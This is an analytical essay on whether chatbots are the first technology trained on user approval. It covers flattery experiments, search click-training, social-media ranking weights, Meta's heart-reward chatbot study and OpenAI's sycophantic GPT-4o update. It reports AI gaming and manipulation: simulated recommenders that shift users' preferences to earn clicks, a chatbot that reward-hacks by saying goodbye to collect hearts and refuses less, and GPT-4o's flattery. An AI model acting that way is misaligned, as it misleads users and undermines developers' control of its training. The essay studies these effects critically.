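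Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to computers, later designed a version of Clippy that people might like. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe how it followed each suggestion with "Was that helpful?" and yes and no buttons, much like a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the user pressed "no", Clippy said it was angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft. Nass based this script on his reading that unpopular people can make friends by finding a shared scapegoat. He designed Clippy to win users' approval, but their clicks only selected its next line.

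Nass had already tested whether praise from a computer affects people. In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a shared task. A later Japanese study of computer messages and mood, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, describes the task as a guessing game in which each participant thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions before the computer guessed it.

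One group received praise presented as sincere, a second received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, the second group felt better, rated their own performance higher, and thought more highly of the interaction and the computer. Their responses were similar to the first group's, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that empty praise works as well as sincere praise.

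Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. Later work supports this conclusion less well than the finding that people like praise from computers. In an experiment published in 2006, Punya Mishra had computers praise or criticise people after easy and hard tasks. As Mishra recounts in *AI’s Honey Trap*, people tend to react badly when another person praises them for an easy success, but they took the computer's praise at face value and liked it. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also use an experiment, based on a structured text conversation, to challenge the view that people treat computers and people alike. If Mishra's result is general, people may be less suspicious of flattery from a machine than from a colleague.

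In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) distinguished a complimentary manner from a readiness to adapt one's stance to the user's, and varied the two independently in an experiment with 224 people. A flattering chatbot does both, whereas Fogg and Nass's 1997 computer could only pay compliments, because it had no stance to adapt.

The first premise is true of all this software on the strict reading, because none of it learned from approval, but on the loose reading it is false of at least Nass's Clippy. These cases also show that conversation, user models and effective praise are not new with chatbots, since all three existed before anyone trained a language model on ratings. But in the earlier software, somebody had to write each compliment in advance and guess that it would please. A model trained on approval can learn which replies please people, in far more situations than a scriptwriter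 could cover.

### How a search engine learns from clicks

Search engine developers would ideally learn from users which pages helped them, but users rarely say. Clicks, however, take almost no effort to collect. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, a 2002 paper by Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University, presented a method for training a search engine on clicks.

For each search, the engine records the query, the results in the order shown, and the links the user clicked. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine", a machine-learning technique, and clicks the first, third and seventh results.

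Joachims explains that we can't simply count those three pages as good and the rest as bad. People seldom look far down a list, so an excellent page in a low position gets no clicks, and they click the most promising of the results they do see, even if none is much good. A search engine at Carnegie Mellon University had used three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was about six for all three.

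A click is better evidence that the user preferred one result to another. A user who reads from the top and clicks the third result has seen the second and passed it over, so the method records that the third page should rank above the second for this query. The click on the seventh result adds four more pairs, because the user had passed over the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result adds none, because no result ranked above it.

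The training program then learns a scoring rule from these pairs. Each page's score is a weighted sum of features, such as how well its title matches the query, whether Google ranks it in the top ten, and how long its web address is. The program looks for the weights $w$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{\text{pairs}} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\text{score}_{\text{clicked}} - \text{score}_{\text{skipped}})\bigr).$$

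A pair adds nothing to the sum if the clicked page outscores the skipped one by at least 1, and it adds more the further the clicked page falls short of that margin. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between that term and the sum. The whole expression is a loss function in the strict sense, and users' clicks supply the pairs.

Joachims tested the method on about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. They used an experimental search engine that pooled results from Google and four competitors. After collecting 260 searches with at least one click, Joachims trained the ranking and blended its results with Google's in a single list, so that users couldn't tell which ranking each link came from. In 88 searches, users clicked more links from the trained ranking 29 times and more from Google's 13 times. The other 46 searches were ties or had no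 clicks. The trained ranking reflected the group's tastes, for instance by moving up pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers. Joachims suggested that the same method could tailor a ranking to an individual.

Preference training has much the same structure, since it also learns a score from people's choices between two options. In one respect, Joachims's search engine fits the second premise better than many chatbots do, because its clicks come from users rather than paid raters.

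Other differences support the argument. A searcher chooses a link from its title and address before reading the page, while a rater comparing two chatbot answers can read both before choosing. Training on clicks can at most move a comforting page to the top of the search results, but preference training can lead a chatbot to write a comforting answer even if no such page exists.

### What Google did with clicks

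Outsiders could only guess how much Google relied on clicks until the US government's antitrust case over its search business brought internal documents into court. One set of slides by Google (2023) includes the lines "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to the slides, the company watched how people reacted to documents and memorised their responses: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." The presenter called this account grossly simplified. In another presentation, Google staff described search as a "two-way dialogue with users", in which a click might show that an image was better than a web result, and a long look might mean that a panel of facts was interesting.

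The ruling on remedies by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes Navboost, a Google system that combines 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, about as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in 17 years. A larger log called Glue adds other behaviour, such as whether users hover over a link and how long they spend on the results page. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described Navboost as a "memorization system" and in effect a giant table. If many people have typed a query before, Google can look up what they clicked.

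A table doesn't help with a new query. Lehman testified to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that other systems looked for patterns in the clicks. If people had clicked in a certain way in 300 similar cases, such a system would predict that they would do the same in the 301st. The patterns became more complex as Google moved to deep learning, the kind of machine learning that language models also use.

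These systems come closer to training on users' reactions in the strict sense than a table of past clicks does. Google also had paid raters, and its RankEmbed ranking models learned from both search logs and the raters' scores for the quality of results. OpenAI later similarly combined thumbs-up clicks with other signals in GPT-4o.

Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) warns that statements in the court papers may not describe how Google Search works today, and that some came from people outside the company. Clicks also have little influence on parts of the results page. For example, Google takes facts such as a shop's opening hours from a database called the Knowledge Graph, which it builds mainly from data feeds.

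Google considered using click data from its search engine to pretrain the Gemini models behind its chatbot, but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. It does use some "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, but the government never explained to the court what kind of data this was or how much it mattered.

The trial evidence complicates Urminsky's contrast between Google and chatbots, since Google had been learning from its users' reactions as well.

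### Whether a click is approval

A click is a form of engagement, and it counts as approval only if someone interprets it that way. People who have found a lump click on pages about cancer, and people who have missed a tax deadline click on pages about penalties. They click because the pages are relevant, even though they don't like what they expect to read. Relevance is what a search engine needs to measure. When someone looks up a library's opening hours, the relevant page is also the one they approve of, so the click can be treated as a sign of either.

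Suppose a host searches for "do I have to invite my sister". The first result is about how exclusion damages families, and the second is called "You don't owe anyone an invitation". The host skips the first and clicks the second. Joachims's method records that the second page should rank higher for this query, but it can't distinguish a page that answers the question better from one that says what the host hoped to hear. If most people who type this query want permission not to invite their sister, the comforting page will rise for everyone who types it, including hosts who haven't decided.

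Google also records whether and how quickly a user comes back from a page. This reflects the user's opinion of the content more directly, because they have at least seen it. The same ambiguity remains, since people leave both useless and unwelcome pages.

A defender can't rule out clicks as approval just because searchers choose only among the links on offer. A rater who picks the better of two answers also chooses only among what is on offer, and that choice is approval under the second premise. A more promising defence is that developers ask raters for a judgement, while nobody asks searchers for one. This distinguishes the rater's choice from the click, but it weakens the argument somewhat, because the judgement comes from someone other than the user.

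Whether search is a counterexample to the first premise therefore depends on what counts as approval. If approval must be a deliberate judgement, the premise holds, though narrowly. If it includes favourable reactions that a company infers from behaviour, Joachims's experiment is already a counterexample, and Google's systems suggest that the practice spread well beyond the laboratory. Either way, some information technologies were trained on their users' reactions before chatbots. Social media feeds are a stronger challenge to the premise, because many of them also learn from likes, which users give on purpose.

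## Recommender systems

Years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) used likes in their recommender systems to decide what to show each person. If that counts as training on user approval, the first premise is false when read strictly.

### How a feed scores a post

In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) explain Facebook's method using an imaginary user called Juan. More than a thousand posts may be waiting when Juan logs in, including a friend's running video and an article about the Milky Way. A light model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely Juan is to like each remaining post, comment on it and so on. Facebook needs a rule for combining these predictions because Juan might be more likely to like the video but more likely to comment on the article.

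The prediction models learn from records of what users did with earlier posts, so users' likes enter the loss function directly. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that Juan will like the running video, and he does. The standard loss function for this kind of prediction gives a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the model had predicted 60%, the loss would have been about 0.5.

X combines its predictions by adding them up, as Li and Gao explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The score of a post for a particular user is

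$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the company gives to that reaction. The feed shows high-scoring posts first.

Suppose a feed has to order two posts for one user, a friend's photo of a new puppy and a stranger's complaint about relatives who expect an invitation to everything. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 3.

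| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Complaint | 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.56 |

With a comment weight of 2, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the complaint scores 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.32, so the photo comes first. Raising the comment weight to 5 gives the photo 0.43 and the complaint 0.56, which reverses the order even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The order changes at a comment weight of about 2.8. Li and Gao make this point about X, describing the prediction of reactions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth.

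Adding the predictions also means that one reaction can make up for the lack of another. A like takes one click and may reflect very little thought, so a post that people will like without reading can reach the top even if hardly anyone will reply. Li and Gao studied posts from the 2024 US election and found that replies made up 33% of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility websites, against 46% for posts linking to high-credibility ones with the same total engagement. In their simulation of X's feed, changing the weights either did little to reduce the advantage of the low-credibility posts or increased it. Holding posts back until the system predicted enough replies or quotations reduced it. These results may not hold on X itself.

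### What YouTube, Facebook and X asked their systems to predict

In 2008, YouTube's early recommendations ranked videos by popularity. A post by a YouTube engineer on the company's official blog describes its later attempts to get closer to what viewers value. YouTube first used clicks, but a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on video after video of someone in a bedroom talking about it. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But viewers may not value all the time they spend watching, and the post gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

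YouTube therefore began to ask viewers what they thought. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges partly through viewer surveys. The surveys ask people to rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube also predicts whether each viewer will like or share a video. In an interview that Search Engine Journal quotes, YouTube's Beaupré says the company wants to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

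The survey model works much like a chatbot's reward model, except that it learns from viewers' own ratings instead of paid raters' choices. YouTube doesn't publish how much weight it gives predicted satisfaction, and it has an obvious interest in describing its product as satisfying. YouTube also limits the role of approval for news and information, because someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For these subjects, the system also uses a model trained on the judgements of human evaluators, who follow written guidelines.

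Facebook's best-known change of objective gave much less weight to approval. In 2018 the company redesigned its feed to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents showing that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

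Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to the documents, the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, though time spent fell. But in a company survey that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased.

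The points system rewarded comments whether they were compliments or insults. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like because they suggested a stronger emotional impression. Facebook later cut the value of the angry emoji to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives two reasons: posts that drew many angry emojis were more likely to contain misinformation, and surveys showed that users disliked seeing the emoji on their own posts.

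The weights Twitter published in 2023 were similarly lopsided. A predicted reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. Li and Gao note that by August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the same release valued copying a link to a post at 40 likes. X also predicts disapproval. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a late 2026 version subtracts about as much for a predicted "not interested" as it adds for 79 predicted likes. Mick is an X user who read the published code with the help of an AI model, so that figure is less certain than the others.

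### Whether this refutes the first premise

A predicted like is a prediction that the user who sees the post will approve of it. All three companies used such predictions. The first premise is false on the strict reading, which requires approval to be part of the loss or the reward.

Approval was only a small part of what Twitter's feed was optimised for in 2023, when a like had half the weight of a retweet and a small fraction of the weight of a reply. This could be offered as a reason to treat chatbots differently, but approval is also only one part of a chatbot's training, alongside correctness, safety and written rules. If a small share is enough to count for chatbots, it should be enough for feeds. YouTube's surveys are also harder to dismiss as engagement, since viewers answer them with a judgement.

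A more technical defence of the premise fails because some recommenders use reinforcement learning. The defence is that a feed's models are trained to predict likes accurately, not to obtain more of them, whereas a chatbot is itself trained to raise a reward model's score. This difference is real for feeds that work this way, since they obtain more likes only by sorting the posts after the predictions are made, which isn't training. But Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that recommenders using reinforcement learning typically take clicks or likes as their reward, and that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use them.

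A defender can still narrow the premise, for example to the claim that no earlier technology was trained on approval to compose answers. But the first question is how far feeds trained on users' reactions gave them what they approved of.

### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's personalised feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then answered questions about each of these tweets, presented in random order, including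 whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The ranked feed contained more angry tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much values typically vary. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

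Users rated the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking evidently served engagement much better than approval, which gives some support to the first premise.

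Milli and colleagues then reordered the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each person by approval, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection expressed less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

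When the researchers selected tweets by what people said they wanted, the selection contained fewer tweets that challenged them, which is close to the third premise about chatbots. The evidence is limited because the analysis was exploratory and used only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen. Readers' feelings about the two political sides also didn't differ significantly between the approval-based selection and Twitter's own. The effect was also avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the selection became much less hostile without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

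The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study covered only one point in time. Some may have followed accounts because the ranked feed recommended them, so the chronological feed may also partly reflect the algorithm.

More recent audits mostly measure what feeds show, without asking users whether they approve. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter's algorithm affected how much election content, partisan content and low-quality information people saw, but these effects were small compared with the differences between users whose networks had different political leanings. Whom people followed seems to have mattered more than how the algorithm ranked content.

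Which accounts a user follows may now matter less to what appears in their feed. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), researchers set up artificial accounts and found that only 20% of the posts in X's default feed came from accounts that the artificial accounts followed. Politicians of the SPD, which then led the government, appeared in the feed 12 times less often than they posted. The researchers suggest that two other parties, the AfD and the BSW, may have appeared more because their posts attract more likes and retweets.

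That explanation would fit a common criticism of such audits, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes. An artificial account has no tastes of its own, so an audit that uses one can't easily separate a bias in the algorithm from the combined preferences of the real users the algorithm learned from. Twitter avoided this problem in an earlier experiment by giving about two million real users a chronological feed. It found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme groups.

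X's treatment of anger may not have changed much either. Bonk (2026) reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that X favours posts meant to provoke people.

### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender can get more clicks by changing users' tastes as well as by discovering them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making users easier to predict. It might do the latter by changing users' interests or by driving away those whose interests are hard to predict.

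Researchers built a simplified simulation of a news site in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users visited more or less often depending on how interesting they found the top article. A simple recommender learned to predict clicks. In a second version, the researchers trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This version predicted clicks better, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

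The extra selection made the difference because it could favour recommenders whose earlier choices had made later predictions easier, while each recommender's own training used only the present click. A company might unintentionally do something similar by testing several versions of a product and keeping the one that does best over a month. The researchers stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that a change in training method can make a system exploit such shifts more.

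*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender, optimised for engagement from the user's next choice, with a far-sighted one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available items could satisfy more easily. Users also chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, and a recommender could get more engagement by steering them towards those tastes.

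The far-sighted recommender did this, scoring 7.49 for engagement against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers valued the chosen items by users' initial preferences, the far-sighted recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The far-sighted recommender's users were engaging with things they wouldn't originally have valued. When the researchers penalised that system for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by the initial preferences rose to 6.21.

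Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of strategy "user tampering". Their definition compares the policy a system learns with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies would recommend different things in some situation, the system is exploiting its ability to change those preferences. The definition doesn't require the system to have a concept of manipulation or an intention to manipulate.

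In their experiment, a recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make such a user more partisan, and therefore more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a 75% chance.

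Simple arithmetic shows why tampering could pay. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% chance each would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit. The recommender would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22, or about 17 in all. (The figure of eight is invented for illustration.)

The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their politics and the second quarter showing them articles from the opposing side. In the second half it mostly showed articles that the users, now more partisan, would click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users and left the centrist alone, because its recommendations couldn't usefully change that user. A cruder policy, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the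 most successful source, earned similar rewards, so polarising users brought the system little or no benefit over this simple alternative.

All three studies used simulated users whose preferences changed in ways the researchers specified. They show that a system can learn to change people's preferences if people respond as assumed and the training lets those changes increase the system's reward. None of them shows a real platform doing so. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The closest evidence here to a direct observation is an experiment, cited by Milli and colleagues, on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. It found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other political side over periods of up to three months, but it doesn't rule out tampering with other preferences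 or over longer periods.

There is better evidence that feeds changed the behavior of the people who write for them. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the 2018 change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, according to the internal report that Hagey and Horwitz describe.

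The theory applies to chatbots too. Krueger and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise in any training on human feedback, because a system can make people easier to satisfy by changing their preferences. Training a chatbot on ratings of single answers does little to reward this, since each rating is given before any change in the user could affect it. Training on whole conversations, or choosing between versions by how often users return, would reward such changes more.

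### Selecting and composing

A natural reply to the counterexample is that a feed, like a search engine, can only select among items other people made, usually for many people, while a chatbot writes a new answer for one person.

The host who left a sister off the guest list might see a popular post titled "You don't owe anyone an invitation" in a feed. Its author has never heard of the sister and may have been thinking of a wedding with 200 guests. Readers can see that the post is general advice and decide whether it applies. A chatbot can tell the host that excluding the sister was right, and give reasons drawn from the host's own account of the quarrel.

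A chatbot can choose from far more possible outputs than a recommender system. Twitter's 2023 system started from about 1,500 candidate tweets for each request, and choosing one of them takes about as much information as answering 11 yes-or-no questions. If a chatbot writing a 100-word reply had just two reasonable options for each word, it would make 100 such choices. That gives 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible replies, far more than the billions of videos on YouTube. Most of those replies would differ only trivially, but training on approval can affect every choice of word, including whether to call the exclusion "understandable" or "unkind".

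Over time, however, a feed that selects posts also indirectly shapes how they are written, because authors respond to what it rewards. The Polish party changed how it wrote after Facebook changed its weights. But the party was writing for voters in general. An author who learns which posts succeed still can't tailor one to a reader whose quarrel they know nothing about.

Feeds of AI-generated items are a useful test of this reply because software both makes and orders the items. Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, which both launched in September 2025, offered feeds of short videos that users had created by typing prompts. An AI model composed each video for the person who typed the prompt. The feed then selected videos for other people to watch, as earlier feeds did, so for those viewers the products were still recommender systems. The reply therefore depends more on whether a system composes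 for the person who receives the result than on whether the author is human.

A feed could generate the next video for one viewer, using that viewer's history and training on whether they liked the result. Nothing about the technology of 2026 obviously prevents this. Such a feed would both compose and personalise content, so the contrast with chatbots would largely disappear. A difference would remain, because people describe their own situation to a chatbot and ask for its opinion, while a video generated for someone who likes videos about family quarrels would not judge that person's own quarrel.

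So the reply is right that chatbots can do something older feeds could not. But as with print, the difference is in what chatbots can produce, so it doesn't support the first premise, which was about training.

### Outrage and adoration

*Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals*, a blog post that offers no data, suggests that the same commercial pressure makes feeds enrage people and chatbots flatter them. It argues that outrage holds a group's attention, but that in private people tend to avoid someone who keeps provoking them, so a product that talks to one person at a time has to praise that person. If this is right, a company that pursued only engagement could still end up with a flattering chatbot, and training on approval would matter less than the third premise claims.

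Evidence from Twitter and Facebook partly supports the first half of this claim. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers slightly happier as well as angrier. YouTube says that when it demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Outrage may increase engagement on a site where people argue about politics, but not on one where most of them come for music and entertainment.

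Outrage and flattery also overlap. A post attacking the other political party implies that readers' own party is right, and Twitter's ranking left users feeling slightly better about their own side. Likewise, a chatbot that calls the sister's anger unreasonable flatters the host and gives them a reason to be angry.

The choice of signal probably explains part of the contrast. Ranking posts by comments will favour those that start arguments, while ranking them by approval will favour those that people are glad to see. When Milli and colleagues replaced Twitter's ranking with one based on users' stated preferences, anger fell and happiness rose. Both rankings were used in a social media feed, which counts against explaining the whole contrast by the difference between groups and individuals.

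To find out why chatbots flatter, researchers would want to compare two chatbots that differ only in their training, one rewarded for thumbs-up clicks and the other for getting users to come back. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o in April 2025 can't show which of these goals explains the flattery, because users also came back more often to the version they preferred.

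## How user approval enters the training of chatbots

Facebook uses likes to train the models that select posts for the feed, but chatbot companies have made different decisions about whether to train on the thumbs-up ratings they collect. The second premise, that the makers of chatbots train them on the user's approval, therefore needs to be checked for each product.

Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) states the premise as many critics do. It says that companies first pay thousands of people to compare answers and choose their favourites, and later also tune the models on feedback from customers, much as social media companies use likes and shares. The article is broadly right about these two sources of feedback, which come from different people. But reinforcement learning can also reward a model for writing code that passes tests, which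 doesn't require affirming anyone, so the article goes too far when it suggests that affirming bad ideas may be inherent to the method.

### Paid raters and their guidelines

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual form of preference training, in which expert annotators judge answers using guidelines that researchers wrote. Meta, where the team works, trains its reward model for helpfulness on comparisons of this kind, covering general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. It trains a separate reward model for safety on annotators' judgements of answers to deliberately harmful requests.

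When raters follow guidelines, their ratings depend on more than their own tastes. Suppose the guidelines tell them to mark down any answer that settles a family quarrel after hearing one side. A rater who thinks the host was right to leave the sister out should still prefer the answer that asks what the sister would say. That rating reflects the company's policy more than the rater's taste, and it doesn't reflect the host's taste at all. No set of guidelines covers everything, though, and raters presumably rely on their own tastes in the remaining cases.

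Strictly speaking, then, ordinary preference training uses rater approval, not user approval. A defender of the argument could reply that the two are close enough, since raters try to imagine what a user would want. Han and colleagues think the gap is large enough to be a problem. They say that annotators' judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users, and that standard training optimises "proxy preferences defined by researchers". They wanted to correct this by including users' own reactions in the reward. Someone worried about flattery might prefer to keep the gap, because a rater who follows guidelines and has no stake in a user's quarrel is probably harder to flatter than the user.

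### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples of replies with and without hearts, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They raised the share of loved replies to 10%, because at the original rate a model could be right almost every time by always predicting no heart. They then trained a reward model on these examples to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.

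This is the same kind of prediction that Facebook makes about likes, and the researchers say they were inspired by recommender systems, including Facebook's. A feed uses the prediction to sort existing posts, but in this training the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the product. The researchers compared hearts, thumbs-up clicks and thumbs-down clicks from each user's first day with whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. The link is weak, since 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance of staying to only about 52%, and ten percentage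 points is 100 times the typical reply's 0.1% chance of getting a heart. The researchers controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but people who like a chatbot for any reason will probably both give hearts and come back.

Han and colleagues treat users' return to a chatbot as a sign of long-term satisfaction. Returning is also a form of engagement, so Meta chose its measure of approval partly for its connection with engagement. A company that trains on approval or engagement may therefore have chosen one as a stand-in for the other.

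The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart score. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of the heart score | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
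| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The smaller gain only just reached statistical significance, and the calculation treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the evidence for that gain may be weaker than it appears. The larger gain, 28%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

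Helpfulness fell by about 4% with one weight and 16% with the other on the reward model's scale, but these percentages don't mean much because the scale's zero is arbitrary. By the standard formula for scores learned from comparisons, the larger drop means annotators would prefer the answer of the version without hearts about 56% of the time. Safety got slightly worse with either weight. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart score discourages refusals. Removing such cases from the training data made little difference, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

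The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers concluded that the heart score was useful only for tone or style, because the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A cheerful answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia might score as well as one that gives Canberra.

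The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Saying goodbye to get hearts is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that its developers didn't intend. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

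A company that cared only about keeping people talking would not want a chatbot that ends conversations early. Approval and engagement can therefore conflict in practice, even when a company has chosen one because it predicts the other. Han and colleagues' results show that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner. They do not show whether it produces the affirmation in the third premise, because the study did not test whether the chatbot agreed with false beliefs or took users' side in quarrels.

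Han and colleagues also found that the heart score could help a company choose which version to release, as well as serve as a reward in training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to reject versions that users are predicted to love less before any user sees them, provided that the company also checks helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

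### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's study reports a test but no permanent release. The flattering update to GPT-4o went out to all users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The user feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the model's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

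Adding a new reward can reduce the influence of existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness and safety made up 70% and 30% of the total weight before the researchers added hearts. Adding hearts at a weight of 0.3 raises the total to 1.3, which leaves helpfulness with 54% and safety with 23%. OpenAI's primary signal may have lost influence in a similar way, though the company's account doesn't describe that signal or give any weights.

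OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but that any of the combined changes may have contributed. It also defends this feedback as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is fair, because a user who clicks thumbs-down when the code doesn't run provides information that a stranger reading the code might miss.

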